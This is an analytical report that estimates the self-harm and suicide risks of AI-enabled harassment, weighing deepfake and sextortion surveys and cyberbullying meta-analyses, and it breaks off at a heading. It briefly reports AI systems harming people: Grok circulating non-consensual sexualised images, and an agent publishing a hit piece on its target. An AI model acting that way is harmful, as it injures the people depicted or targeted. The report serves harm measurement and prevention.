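# Estimating the severe mental health harms of AI-enabled harassment, and ranking them among AI risks

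## What is being estimated

AI-enabled harassment is the abuse of a person in which artificial intelligence (AI) makes the content, finds or contacts the target, or automates the abuse. The best-known example is the sexual deepfake, an AI-made or AI-altered sexual image or video of a real person. Estimates of the effect of such abuse on mental health have to rely on older research into cyberbullying victimisation, which means being the target of aggression through electronic media. In most of that research, victims have worse mental health than their peers, but researchers dispute how much of the difference the bullying causes.

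*Self-Harm, Suicidal Behaviours, and Cyberbullying in Children and Young People* (John, Glendenning and colleagues, 2018) pooled studies of people under 25. Compared with other young people, victims of cyberbullying had 2.35 times the odds of self-harm and 2.57 times the odds of a suicide attempt. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) *Adolescent Victimization and Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors* (Baldwin, Arseneault and colleagues, 2019) studied 2,232 British twins and counted how many of seven types of severe victimisation, one of them online, each had experienced. Each additional type was associated with 2.38 times the odds of self-harm, close to the pooled figure. Allowing for genes, upbringing and each child's earlier vulnerabilities reduced the figure to 1.50. For suicide attempts it fell from 3.14 to 1.28, and the data could no longer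 rule out there being no effect.

An analyst who starts from the uncorrected numbers will arrive at a harm two to three times as large for self-harm as one who starts from the corrected ones, and the gap for attempts may be wider. Before choosing between them, it helps to be clear about which abuse, which outcomes and which arithmetic the estimate involves. (In the United States, anyone who needs support can call or text 988, the national suicide and crisis lifeline.)

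### The forms of harassment, and what AI changes

The main forms of AI-enabled harassment, including faked nude pictures, blackmail and impersonation, all existed before AI, so the useful quantity to estimate is the difference AI makes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls this "uplift", meaning how much more harm an actor did with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth.

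AI lets people make sexual deepfakes from ordinary photographs. Someone who wanted to humiliate a classmate with a sexual image once needed a real one or considerable editing skill. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) describes "nudification", in which AI tools strip or alter the clothing in a photo to fabricate a nude or sexualised image. An early official warning, the FBI's June 2023 public notice *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*, traced the source pictures mostly to social media accounts and the open internet. Many victims did not know the images existed until someone else told them, and a survey cannot count abuse that respondents have not discovered.

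Sexual deepfakes and sextortion both belong to the wider category of image-based abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or fake. Sextortion is the threat to release sexual images in order to get money, more images or compliance. AI lets blackmailers do this without first obtaining a real sexual image. By April 2023 the FBI was seeing more victims who reported threats with fake images, and the perpetrators typically wanted payment or real sexual images. Never having taken a sexual photo therefore no longer protects someone from sextortion. In *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), a survey report from Thorn, a US nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, a 13-year-old boy still reasoned that nobody could threaten him with a naughty picture because he had never taken one.

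Much sextortion and image-based abuse involves no AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) warned in 2026 about thieves who trick people into giving up access codes, then steal and leak their real explicit images. Thorn's survey question covered "real or fake" images together, which is sensible for measuring sextortion but leaves AI's share unknown.

A perpetrator may impersonate the victim, to embarrass them or turn others against them, or may pose as a stranger, friend or romantic prospect to reach the victim. AI can now supply deepfake audio and video for this, as well as photographs and plausible chat messages. Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users, and someone could use the same technique to torment a particular person.

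Automated abuse is the least documented kind of AI-enabled harassment. Bots have sent hostile messages for years, but newer AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) can also write new material about one individual and publish it. In November 2026, Matias (2026), a researcher of online communities, publicly asked whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. He linked to a single case, a blogger's account of an agent that had published a hit piece about its target, and he expects more. An estimate made today rests almost entirely on evidence about image-based abuse and ordinary cyberbullying.

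Harm to people from their own conversations with chatbots is a separate question from harm caused by AI-enabled harassment, and the two figures should not be added together. Nobody is harassing the chatbot user, different people are exposed, and the right comparison is with similar people who do not use chatbots in that way. The two can overlap, however, because harassed children may ask chatbots for help. According to Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026), children who had experienced an online sexual interaction were twice as likely to seek help from a chatbot as children who had been bullied online. If a chatbot gives a harassed child bad advice, the advice is a further cause of harm, and an analyst has to state whether the estimate includes it.

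The older research matches these forms only loosely. Kasturiratna, Hartanto and colleagues (2024), in *Umbrella review of meta-analyses on the risk factors, protective factors, consequences*, report that researchers have no agreed definition of cyberbullying. Their own is broad enough to include sextortion, while other researchers count only aggression between peers. Many of the studies that John and colleagues pooled relied on one yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone had bullied the respondent electronically in the past 12 months. A pupil who received a few cruel texts and a pupil whose fake nude went round the school would both answer yes. The resulting effect size averages very unequal experiences and may well understate the harm of the worst.

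### The outcomes, from distress to death

The outcomes range from distress (fear, shame, low mood) to suicidal ideation, self-harm, suicide attempt and death by suicide. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan. Self-harm is deliberate self-injury or self-poisoning, whatever the intent. Studies measure these outcomes differently. Baldwin and colleagues counted either a suicide plan or the thought that it would be better to be dead as ideation. To measure self-harm, they asked whether people had tried to hurt themselves to cope with stress or emotional pain.

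One outcome cannot stand in for another, most plainly because their frequencies differ so much. Of the 2,055 twins with complete data, 13.2% reported suicidal ideation between the ages of 12 and 18, 13.4% reported self-harm and 3.8% reported a suicide attempt. None had died by suicide. *Genes, brains and self-harm*, on the National Elf Service, a British site that summarises mental health research, reports that about one in four adolescents have ever harmed themselves and that the UK suicide rate at ages 15 to 24 is about 9 per 100,000. The first figure is cumulative and the second is annual, but even over ten years at that rate, self-harm would be several hundred times as common as suicide.

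Self-harm and suicide are also different kinds of outcome. Many people harm themselves with no wish to die, and most young people who self-injure do not go on to die by suicide, although self-harm is among the strongest predictors of it. So an increase in self-harm does not mean an equal proportional increase in deaths, and harassment might raise one much more than the other. None of the studies that John and colleagues reviewed had death by suicide as an outcome, so any estimate of deaths depends on an additional, weaker inference.

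Labels also cause confusion. In that review, "suicidal behaviours" covers thoughts and plans as well as attempts, so a doubling of suicidal behaviours is easily misreported in headlines as a doubling of attempts. Deaths are a tail harm in the sense that a few of the very many people exposed are gravely harmed. The term can also mean a single event that harms many people at once.

### The chain of the estimate

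For any one outcome, the estimate is a multiplication:

harm = people exposed × extra risk for each × weight given to the outcome

Extra risk is the exposed group's probability of the outcome minus what that probability would have been without the exposure. The weight is how bad one case is compared with others, for example in years of healthy life lost. The analyst repeats the calculation for each outcome and adds up the results, taking care not to double-count anyone who reports more than one of ideation, self-harm and an attempt. These groups overlapped heavily in the twin study.

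The figures for each factor are easy to misread. UNICEF's modelled figure of 1.2 million children in 11 countries with sexual deepfakes made of them in a year counts people, while the number in EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) counts tips to a US child-protection hotline. Those tips do not correspond to unique victims and often do not establish what AI did. For the second factor, Thorn's *The state of sextortion in 2025* (2025) reports that 1 in 7 victims harmed themselves as a result of sextortion. That figure relies on the victims' own account of the cause and does not show how many would have self-harmed anyway, so it is not a direct estimate of the extra risk.

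Errors at each step of the estimate multiply. If the exposure count is double its true value and the extra risk is triple, the total will be six times its true value.

| Step | What it requires | Section |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | The number of victims, and how many AI adds | Counting the people exposed and the share AI adds |
| Extra risk, uncorrected | Differences between victims and others | What cyberbullying studies find about self-harm and suicide attempts; What studies of image-based abuse, sextortion and deepfakes find |
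| Extra risk, corrected | The part of the difference with other causes | Correcting for confounding; Testing whether distress comes before the harassment |
| Extra risk of death | A link from survey outcomes to mortality | From survey answers to suicide deaths |
| Weight and total | Values for each outcome, then the multiplication | Calculating the extra harm, with a worked example |
| Comparison with other AI risks | A scale of severity, and a rule for disputed evidence | How AI risk frameworks rank severity; Ranking the risk when the causal evidence is disputed |

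### The statistics, in one invented example

Suppose 1,000 pupils answer a survey about the past year. The counts below are made up, though the proportions are realistic.

| Group | Pupils | Self-harmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassed, all | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Not harassed, all | 900 | 135 | 15% |
| Harassed, depressed beforehand | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Not harassed, depressed beforehand | 180 | 63 | 35% |
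| Harassed, not depressed beforehand | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Not harassed, not depressed beforehand | 720 | 72 | 10% |

In the first two rows, the odds of self-harm are 30 to 70, or 0.43, among harassed pupils and 135 to 765, or 0.18, among the others. The **odds ratio** is the first divided by the second, 2.43. The **risk ratio** is the share of harassed pupils who self-harmed divided by the share of the others who did, 30% by 15%, or 2.0. The difference between the shares, 15 percentage points, is the extra risk from harassment only if the harassed pupils would otherwise have self-harmed at the same rate as the others.

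A **confidence interval** shows how far chance could have moved the result. The usual 95% interval for this odds ratio runs from 1.53 to 3.87. If researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. With ten times as many pupils in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 2.10 and 2.81. When an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect, but may also be compatible with a large one. For example, the twin study's corrected interval for attempts ran from 0.83 to 1.98. A narrow interval means only that chance error is small, so a huge survey can still measure the wrong thing.

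**Confounding** is the main way for that to happen. It occurs when a third factor raises both the chance of being harassed and the chance of self-harm. In the invented survey, 60% of the harassed pupils were already depressed, against 20% of the others. The remaining rows separate pupils by whether they had earlier depression. Among those who did, 40% of the harassed pupils self-harmed, against 35% of the others. Among those who did not, the rates were 15% and 10%. The extra risk is 5 points in both groups, a third of the 15 points in the raw comparison. For the 100 harassed pupils, that means 5 additional cases of self-harm rather than 15. Real confounders are harder to handle, because researchers can account only for those they have measured or designed the study to rule out.

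With **reverse causation**, the distress comes first and makes harassment more likely, perhaps because an unhappy pupil is isolated or spends more time online. If some of the 30 harassed pupils had begun to self-harm before anyone targeted them, the harassment did not start the self-harm, though it may have made it worse. A survey that asks about both over the same 12 months cannot show which came first. Kasturiratna and colleagues describe the link between cyberbullying and psychological problems as running in both directions, and John and colleagues acknowledge that the studies in their review could not account for reverse causation.

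There remains the gap between 2.43 and 2.0. When an outcome is rare, almost everybody is in the "no" column, odds and risks are nearly equal, and the two ratios agree. When the outcome is common, the odds ratio is further from 1. With *p* as the risk in the unexposed group, the conversion is

risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* × odds ratio)

Here *p* is 0.15, and 2.43 ÷ 1.21 gives 2.0. The correction is negligible for suicide deaths, where *p* is near 0.0001, but not for self-harm. *Initiation and stability of self‐harm in adolescence and early adulthood* (Marzecki, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 18.8% of UK adolescents self-harm.

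Odds ratios are easy to misread as risk ratios because they are awkward to put into words. John and colleagues write that victims are 2.35 "times as likely" to self-harm. They add that the two ratios diverge only when the effect is large and the group is already at high risk, and that the effect is large either way. That is reasonable for judging whether an effect is large, but not for multiplying a baseline rate by the ratio. An analyst who read the invented 2.43 as a risk ratio would put self-harm among harassed pupils at 36%, and the raw difference at 21 points instead of 15.

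An odds ratio overstates the risk ratio more as it gets larger. *The relationship between self-harm and bullying behaviour* (Myklestad and Straiton, 2021) reports a survey of Norwegian adolescents, 15% of whom had self-harmed in the past year. It gives the risk as five times higher for bullied pupils than for those not involved in bullying. The study used logistic regression, which yields odds ratios, so the five is most likely an odds ratio. If 12% of the uninvolved pupils had self-harmed, an odds ratio of five would mean that about 41% of the bullied pupils had, a risk ratio of 3.4. A risk ratio of five would mean 60%.

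## Counting the people exposed and the share AI adds

In surveys from 2024 and 2025, estimates of the share of teenagers who have been the target of a sexual deepfake range from about 2% to more than a third. A sensible working estimate is that 3% of teenagers a year learn that someone has made one of them, with a plausible range of 2% to 11%. A reasonable guess is that a little over half of those teenagers would have escaped such abuse without AI, but this figure is less certain because it depends on what the perpetrators would otherwise have done.

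### The surveys side by side

Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 online in autumn 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Six per cent said that, to their knowledge, someone had made deepfake nudes of them, and the rate was the same among those under 18. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports a rate six times as high. Among 557 American teenagers surveyed in January 2025, 36.3% said someone had made a naked AI image of them without permission, and 33.2% said someone had shared one.

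UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) has the most careful sampling. During 2024 and 2025, researchers surveyed nationally representative samples of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of nine countries. They asked how often in the past year "someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me", and counted every answer except "never" as a yes. The share of children reporting this ranged from 0.4% in Montenegro to 4.3% in North Macedonia and averaged 2.0%.

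Scaled to the populations of those countries, this comes to 1.11 million children. UNICEF's better-known figure of 1.2 million, from February 2026, came from the same project but covered 11 countries, so the lower number does not mean that the abuse declined. Both totals are modelled from small numbers of affected children. An average of 2% across nine samples of 1,000 is roughly 180 children, and Montenegro's 0.4% is about four.

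Other surveys asked young people whether they had made such images. Fowler's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* describes a nationally representative survey of 1,314 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology. In that survey, 8% said they had made AI sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls). *The Phenomenon of Deep Nudes* (2025) describes a 2024 survey of 27,336 Czech primary and secondary pupils, in which 2.77% said they had used AI to make a nude picture from a photograph. Boys were 3.56 times as likely as girls to have done so.

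| Survey | Who answered | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 1,200 people in the US aged 13–20, online, autumn 2024 | Someone has made deepfake nudes of the respondent, at any time | 6% |
| Steel | 557 US teenagers aged 13–17, opt-in online panel, January 2025 | A peer has made a naked AI image of the respondent without permission, at any time | 36.3% |
| UNICEF | About 9,000 internet users aged 12–17 in nine countries, household samples, 2024–25 | Someone used AI to make fake sexual images or videos of the respondent, past year | 2.0% on average |
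| Fowler | 1,314 US teenagers aged 13–17, nationally representative, published 2026 | The respondent has made AI sexual content | 8% |
| *The Phenomenon of Deep Nudes* | 27,336 Czech pupils, 2024 | The respondent has made a nude image from a photograph with AI | 2.77% |

### Why the answers differ sixfold

Chance does not explain the gap between the Thorn and Steel figures, because their 95% intervals do not overlap. Thorn's runs from about 5% to 7% and Steel's from about 32% to 40%.

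Recruitment could explain much of the gap. Steel's respondents came from a Qualtrics survey panel, whose members sign up in advance and receive rewards such as gift cards. Qualtrics used quotas to match the demographics of American teenagers, but quotas cannot make the people who agree to take part resemble those who refuse. Of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form, which included the survey questions, 967 agreed. Steel acknowledges that the children of parents who declined may differ. If none of those children had been victims, the rate among all 9,098 families would be 3.9%. That assumption is extreme, and many parents probably declined for reasons unrelated to their child's experience, but it shows that selection alone could produce the whole gap.

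Careless answers push up the figures for rare experiences. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people surveyed are victims. If half the victims hide it, the count falls by 10. If only 3% of the other 980 click at random on a five-point scale where four of the points count as a yes, the count rises by about 24. Steel used such a scale, running from "never" to "on a regular basis". The options also described the respondent's own conduct ("I have never done this"), which is awkward for a question about what somebody else did.

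Qualtrics and Steel screened out bots, people who rushed and people who failed an attention check. Even so, 264 of the 936 people who started the survey gave an age outside 13 to 17, although parents had signed up their children as suitable. Some of the 264 may have been parents or siblings, and anyone of the wrong age who claimed to be 13 to 17 would have stayed in the sample. Inattention alone is unlikely to explain the results, though, because about 41% of the final sample would have had to answer at random to turn a true rate of 6% into 36%.

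Steel's other results are just as far from those of other surveys, which is another reason for caution. In Steel's sample, 55% had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves. Common Sense Media found that 8% had made AI sexual content of any kind, and 2% of Thorn's respondents had made a deepfake nude of another person. Steel also cites a pooled estimate that 14.8% of young people had made ordinary sexual images of themselves, and it would be odd if AI versions were nearly four times as common. Victimisation in Steel's sample did not vary with age. A parent was in the room for a fifth of the sample, and their answers did not differ detectably from the rest. Both results would be surprising for a sexual experience that teenagers usually hide.

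Common Sense Media's data also allow a rough check on the number of victims. In those data, 44% of teenagers had seen sexual content that they believed was AI-made, and nearly a quarter of those said it showed them or someone they knew. So fewer than 11% of all teenagers had seen AI sexual content depicting themselves. Steel's figure could still be right if most victims had heard about the image without seeing it, but that is a large assumption.

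Steel's definitions could also bias the estimate in either direction. Steel asked only about images made by other teenagers, a narrower question than Thorn's, and therefore argues that the 36.3% is a lower bound. But Steel's description of nudification tools covered any software showing "what individuals might look like without clothing", so some respondents may have been thinking of pranks or filters that others would not call a sexual deepfake.

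Thorn's wording could have caused an undercount, because only 31% of its teenage respondents had heard the term "deepfake nudes". In a June 2024 UK survey for Internet Matters' *The new face of digital abuse* (2024), 61% of children did not know or understand the word "deepfake". UNICEF avoided the problem by describing the act in plain words.

The surveys also cover different periods. Thorn and Steel set no time limit, while UNICEF asked about one year, which should give a lower rate. UNICEF also warns against ranking the countries it surveyed, since a high figure may mean that children there recognise abuse more readily and feel safer reporting it.

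Thorn's data give a rough idea of how many victims the surveys miss because the victims have not discovered the image. Of the 24 young people in its sample who had made deepfake nudes, 27% had never shown them to anyone, though a percentage based on so few people is very rough. If the same proportion held for images generally and none of those victims found out, the true number of victims would be about 1.4 times the reported number. These missing victims matter less for an estimate of mental health harm, because a person who never learns of an image cannot be distressed by knowing of it. They do matter when an image circulates without the victim's knowledge and classmates begin to treat them differently.

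### A low, a central and a high figure

Averaging the surveys would let Steel's outlying result dominate, so it is better to choose one quantity and estimate it from each source. The most useful quantity for estimating harm is the share of teenagers who learn in a given year that someone has made a sexual deepfake of them.

| | Share per year | Per million teenagers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 20,000 | UNICEF's average across nine countries |
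| Central | 3% | 30,000 | Thorn's 6%, spread over two years |
| High | 11% | 110,000 | Common Sense Media's ceiling, treated as if it were all victims and all in one year |

The central figure assumes that the experiences Thorn recorded had accumulated over the roughly two years since image generators first reached the public. If most of them had happened in the final year, the annual rate would be closer to 6%. The low figure is based on the best sampling, but the nine countries are Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia. Applying it to the United States or western Europe means assuming that the rate is the same there. The high figure is deliberately generous, since most of the people who recognised somebody in an AI image presumably recognised someone other than themselves.

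Steel's 36% is best used as a stress test. If a conclusion about the size of the harm depends on more than a third of teenagers being victims, the evidence does not support it.

These numbers may already be too low for late 2026, because Thorn, Steel and UNICEF all finished collecting their data by the end of 2025. UNICEF also did not ask about AI in its first round of surveys, which leaves no baseline for measuring growth, according to The Next Web's *UNICEF study finds 60% of online child sexual abuse*. School records are unlikely to fill the gap, because many educators know little about the risk, according to survey data reported in Banerji (2026), *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*.

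Evidence on adults is much thinner. Thorn's sample included people only up to age 20, and 10% of its young adult women reported being targets, a higher rate than in the whole sample. Of the 24 people who had made images, 62% had made one of an adult and 36% had made one of a minor. Adults may therefore make up a large part of the total, and an analyst who has figures only for teenagers should report the adult number as unknown, not zero.

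### Sextortion before and after AI

Unlike the deepfake surveys, the surveys on sextortion have repeated a question over nearly a decade. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *Sextortion and Teen Suicide* reports that 5% of about 5,000 American middle and high school pupils had experienced it in 2016. The figure was 5.3% in 2019 and 15.4% in May 2025, when the centre surveyed 3,500 teenagers aged 13 to 17.

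The data cannot show that AI caused the tripling, even though the increase was recorded after image generators appeared. The centre's definition of sextortion does not distinguish real images from fake ones. The last two surveys were six years apart, and the increase could have happened at any point between them.

Sexting also became more common, which gave blackmailers more real images to use. The share of American teenagers who had sent a sexual image rose from 14% in 2019 to 23.9% in 2025, according to Particle's *National Study Finds Teen Sexting Rising Sharply*. If sextortion had risen in proportion to sexting, it would have gone from 5.3% to about 9%, a little over a third of the actual increase. The remaining six points or so have several possible causes, including AI, organised blackmail for money and greater willingness to report.

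The same survey allows a rough limit on how much sextortion AI could have made possible by fabricating images. Of the teenagers who had sent a sexual image, 49.6% had been targets of sextortion. These targets made up 11.9% of all teenagers, while 15.4% of all teenagers had experienced sextortion. The percentages appear to come from one survey, since PsyPost's *New sexting study reveals an alarming reality for teens* lists Justin Patchin, co-director of the Cyberbullying Research Center, as an author of the sexting study, which had 3,466 respondents in 2025. About 3.5% of teenagers, less than a quarter of the victims, had therefore experienced sextortion without ever having sent a sexual image. For these victims, a fabricated picture would have made the threat possible.

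Even in this group, not every case involved AI. A blackmailer may have bluffed, hacked an account or filmed someone secretly, and some respondents may have denied sending an image that they did send. The limit could also miss cases that did involve AI, because it applies only to fabricated images. AI could help a blackmailer pose convincingly as a girlfriend and obtain a real picture, and that victim would be counted among those who had sent one.

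Estimates of sextortion from elsewhere vary mainly with the definition. Thorn found that 20% of American teenagers had experienced it, counting threats that involved images "people might believe are of them". Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues found in *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* that 11.3% of 1,953 adolescents had ever experienced it. In UNICEF's nine countries, an average of 2% of children reported that someone had threatened to share sexual images of them within a single year. Adding any of these to the deepfake figures would count people blackmailed with fakes twice.

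### New victims and new perpetrators

The share AI adds is the proportion of sexual deepfake victims who would otherwise have suffered no comparable abuse. If a boy who would have spread a cruel rumour makes a fake nude instead, AI has changed the form of the abuse and perhaps its severity, but not the number of victims. The number of sexual deepfakes therefore doesn't measure the harm that AI adds.

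Perpetrators can make a fake without the victim's cooperation, so the clearest harm AI adds is to people who would not otherwise have been victims. In Thorn's survey, 13% of those aged 13 to 17 had shared a sexual image of themselves. If perpetrators chose targets regardless of whether they had shared one, 87% of the teenagers in deepfakes would have had no such image for anyone to leak. That figure is probably too high, because teenagers who share images may also be more exposed to the people who make fakes, and because someone can take a sexual picture of a person who has never shared one.

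Across the nine countries in UNICEF's figures, 1.11 million children reported AI-made sexual images of themselves, and about 800,000 reported that someone had shared sexual images of them without permission. Even if the two groups overlapped as much as possible in each country, some 330,000 children, or 30% of the deepfake victims, would have had a fake made of them and no image shared. Most of these children are in Pakistan, where 1.2% reported deepfakes and 0.1% reported shared images, which is about twelve children in the sample against one. The 30% is a rough lower limit, and the true share is probably well above it because so much overlap is unlikely.

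AI may also create perpetrators who would otherwise have done nothing. A 17-year-old told Common Sense Media's researchers that there were no "hurdles or anything you have to jump over". Of Thorn's 24 makers, 70% had downloaded the tool from their device's app store. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 face-swapping apps that could produce sexual deepfakes. Ease of use also raises the number of victims per perpetrator. Fowler cites an Iowa case in which boys used a website to make fake nudes of about 50 classmates.

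The reasons that makers give suggest that some probably would not have acted without AI, while others might have caused harm by other means. One 15-year-old in Thorn's survey acted out of curiosity, "just to see what it would look like", and probably would not have made anything equivalent by hand. A 14-year-old wanted revenge for being bullied and might well have found another way to get it.

### The Grok episode

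The supply of sexual deepfakes grew suddenly in early 2026. To Vima's *UNICEF warns 1 million children exposed to AI deepfakes* describes how Grok, the AI chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, circulated semi-nude and sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent. Before this, perpetrators usually had to find a specialised tool, make the image and then post it somewhere, but a chatbot inside a social network lets them do all of this in one place, in front of an audience. In its February statement, UNICEF warned that the risks grow when companies embed such tools directly into platforms where manipulated images spread quickly.

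An episode like this is unusually useful for separating AI's effect from other causes. Teenagers' sexting habits and the number of hostile people online do not change much in a few weeks, so a jump in abusive images over that time is almost entirely due to the tool. If the number falls again once the company restricts the tool, that strengthens the evidence that the tool caused the jump.

A count of images is not a count of victims, however, and the conversion takes several steps:

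people exposed = images × share showing real people who did not consent ÷ images per person × share who find out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers find 10,000 sexualised images. If 60% show real people who did not consent, and there are four images of each person, they depict 1,500 people. If 40% of those people find out, 600 belong in an estimate of distress. The result is sensitive to the number of images per person, since users may make hundreds of images of a celebrity and one of a neighbour.

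Hotline reports raise the same difficulty, because much of their growth probably reflects better detection, more reporting by companies and images that depict nobody real. A news article about UNICEF's warning put AI-facilitated child abuse cases in the United States at 4,700 in 2023 and more than 67,000 in 2024. If those are tips to the CyberTipline, the US child-protection hotline, they belong to the same series as the more than 400,000 AI-linked tips it received in the first half of 2025. Surveys don't show a similar rise. In 2023, 11% of Thorn's respondents aged 9 to 17 believed that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. A year later, 12% of those aged 13 to 20 knew someone who had made or passed on such images of minors. The surveys differ in ages and wording, so they are only loosely comparable, but they would probably still have shown a rise in victims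 if it had been fourteenfold, as it was for reported cases.

### From victims to added victims

A workable range for the share AI adds is 30% to 87%, with a midpoint of about 60%. The lower figure is the lower limit from UNICEF's data, and the upper is the share of teenagers in Thorn's survey who had never shared a sexual image. These figures are judgements based on indirect evidence, because the surveys did not establish what perpetrators would have done without the tool. Perpetrators who would have harassed their victims another way lower the share, while those who made images out of idle curiosity raise it.

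| | Learn of a deepfake in a year | Share that AI adds | Added victims per 1,000 teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 30% | 6 |
| Central | 3% | 60% | 18 |
| High | 11% | 87% | 96 |

The high figure is 16 times the low one. This range exaggerates the uncertainty because it assumes that both inputs are at their lowest or both at their highest, which is unlikely. Most of the spread comes from the number of victims, which varies more than fivefold, while the added share varies about threefold. Better surveys would therefore narrow the estimate more than better arguments about substitution.

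The central estimate of added victims is 12 per 1,000 lower than the central estimate of all victims. The analysis should still account for these 12, because AI may have made their abuse worse than the abuse they would otherwise have suffered. A realistic image, for example, is more persuasive than a rumour. Including these victims requires an estimate of the difference in harm between a deepfake and the abuse it replaced.

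## What cyberbullying studies find about self-harm and suicide attempts

Victims of cyberbullying have a little over twice the odds of self-harm and suicide attempts that non-victims have, before adjusting for other factors. This probably overstates the effect of the online abuse, because nearly two-thirds of victims are also bullied offline, and studies that follow the same pupils over time find weaker and less consistent results.

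### The uncorrected associations

The usual starting point is the set of pooled odds ratios that John and colleagues published in 2018.

| Outcome | Studies | Participants | Odds ratio (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 11 | 85,967 | 2.35 (1.65–3.34) | 94% |
| Suicide attempt | 10 | 85,541 | 2.57 (1.69–3.90) | 95% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 16 | 103,774 | 2.15 (1.70–2.71) | 90% |
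| Any suicidal behaviour (thoughts, plans or attempts) | 21 | 116,616 | 2.10 (1.73–2.55) | 92% |

Of the 33 articles in the review, 28 reported cross-sectional surveys, which measure bullying and self-harm at the same time. Three compared people with and without the outcome, one compared countries, and only one followed a group of young people over time. Four articles used matching or a similar technique to make victims and non-victims comparable. John and colleagues could not adjust for earlier mental disorders or offline bullying, which they call perhaps the biggest limitation of their review.

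The last column, I², is the share of the variation between study results that chance does not explain. John and colleagues count 75% or more as high, and all four values are at least 90%. Restricting the analysis to school-based samples did not reduce the variation.

The interval of 1.65 to 3.34 shows the uncertainty about the average effect across all settings. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in one new setting would probably fall, is much wider. Calculated from the between-study variance that John and colleagues report, it runs from about 0.6 to 9 for self-harm and from about 0.6 to 12 for suicide attempts. These limits are rough because each pool has only 10 or 11 studies. But AI-enabled harassment is a new setting, so the wider range is the relevant one for applying the pooled figure to it.

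The figures for cyberbullying are close to those for in-person bullying. John and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by van Geel and colleagues that found odds ratios of 2.23 for suicidal thoughts and 2.55 for suicide attempts among victims of in-person bullying. The uncorrected evidence gives little reason to think that abuse does more damage simply because it happens online.

### Separating online from offline bullying

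Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Traditional bullying and cyberbullying in the digital age*, pooled 42 studies with 266,888 participants aged 8 to 20. In the studies that measured how the two kinds of bullying overlap, about 15.5% of pupils were bullied only offline, 4% only online and 6.8% both. Of the pupils who were cyberbullied, 63% were also bullied at school.

| Odds ratio compared with other pupils (95% interval) | Offline only | Online only | Both |
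|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 3.08 (2.12–4.46) | 3.52 (2.38–5.20) | 6.64 (4.14–10.64) |
| Self-harm | 2.70 (1.86–3.91) | 3.57 (3.20–3.98) | 5.57 (2.11–16.00) |
| Suicide attempt | 2.61 (1.50–4.55) | 3.52 (2.50–4.98) | 7.82 (3.83–15.93) |

The intervals for "offline only" and "online only" overlap for every outcome, so these data cannot establish that online bullying is more harmful. Li and colleagues also mixed crude and adjusted odds ratios. They explain that their three-group results are higher than their two-group results because more of the three-group ratios are crude. The table is therefore more useful for comparing the groups than for estimating the absolute size of any effect.

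If 3% of pupils who are not bullied attempt suicide over some period, the odds ratios for attempts imply rates of about 7.5% among pupils bullied only offline, 9.8% among those bullied only online and 19.5% among those bullied both ways. The rate for pupils bullied both ways is 16.5 points higher than for pupils who are not bullied, but offline bullying alone is associated with a 4.5-point increase, so at most 12 points can be attributed to online bullying. Even 12 is probably too high, because pupils bullied in both settings are likely to suffer more frequent and more serious bullying in each than pupils bullied in only one.

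Which of these comparisons applies to AI-enabled harassment depends on whether the victim was already being bullied. If AI brings abuse to a pupil whom nobody was bullying, the right comparison is between online-only victims and pupils who suffer no bullying. If pupils who already bully someone at school add a fake nude, it is between victims of both kinds of bullying and offline-only victims. For attempts, that gives 7.82 divided by 2.61, or about 3.0. Applying the full 7.82 to such a victim would count the effect of the school bullying as an effect of AI.

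The overlap also distorts the results of studies that record only whether pupils have been cyberbullied. Many of the cyberbullied pupils are also bullied offline, which raises the odds ratio, but the comparison group includes pupils bullied only offline, which lowers it. With the invented 3% and the group sizes that Li and colleagues report, the first effect is larger, and comparing cyberbullied pupils with all others would give an odds ratio for suicide attempts of 4.8 instead of 3.5.

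John and colleagues found the opposite pattern. When they kept only studies that separated cyberbullying from offline bullying or controlled for offline bullying, the odds ratio for self-harm rose from 2.35 to 3.09. They suggest that cyberbullying could therefore have the greater effect of the two, but warn that this comparison includes far fewer articles. It included only five for self-harm, so the odds ratio may have risen just because of which articles were left.

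A larger analysis indicates that controlling for offline bullying lowers the association. With that control, Barlett, Kowalski and Wilson (2023), in *Meta-analyses of the predictors and outcomes of cyberbullying perpetration and victimization*, found a correlation of 0.16 between cyberbullying victimisation and suicide outcomes, across data on 384,899 people. By the standard conversion, this corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8. It is the lowest of the 16 correlations for self-harm and suicidal outcomes that Kasturiratna and colleagues collected in their umbrella review (a review of meta-analyses). The others range from 0.20 to 0.40. Barlett and colleagues' work also received the lowest score of any meta-analysis on the umbrella review's quality checklist, 6 out of 11, but its size makes it better evidence on this point than a subset of five studies.

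### Studies that follow pupils over time

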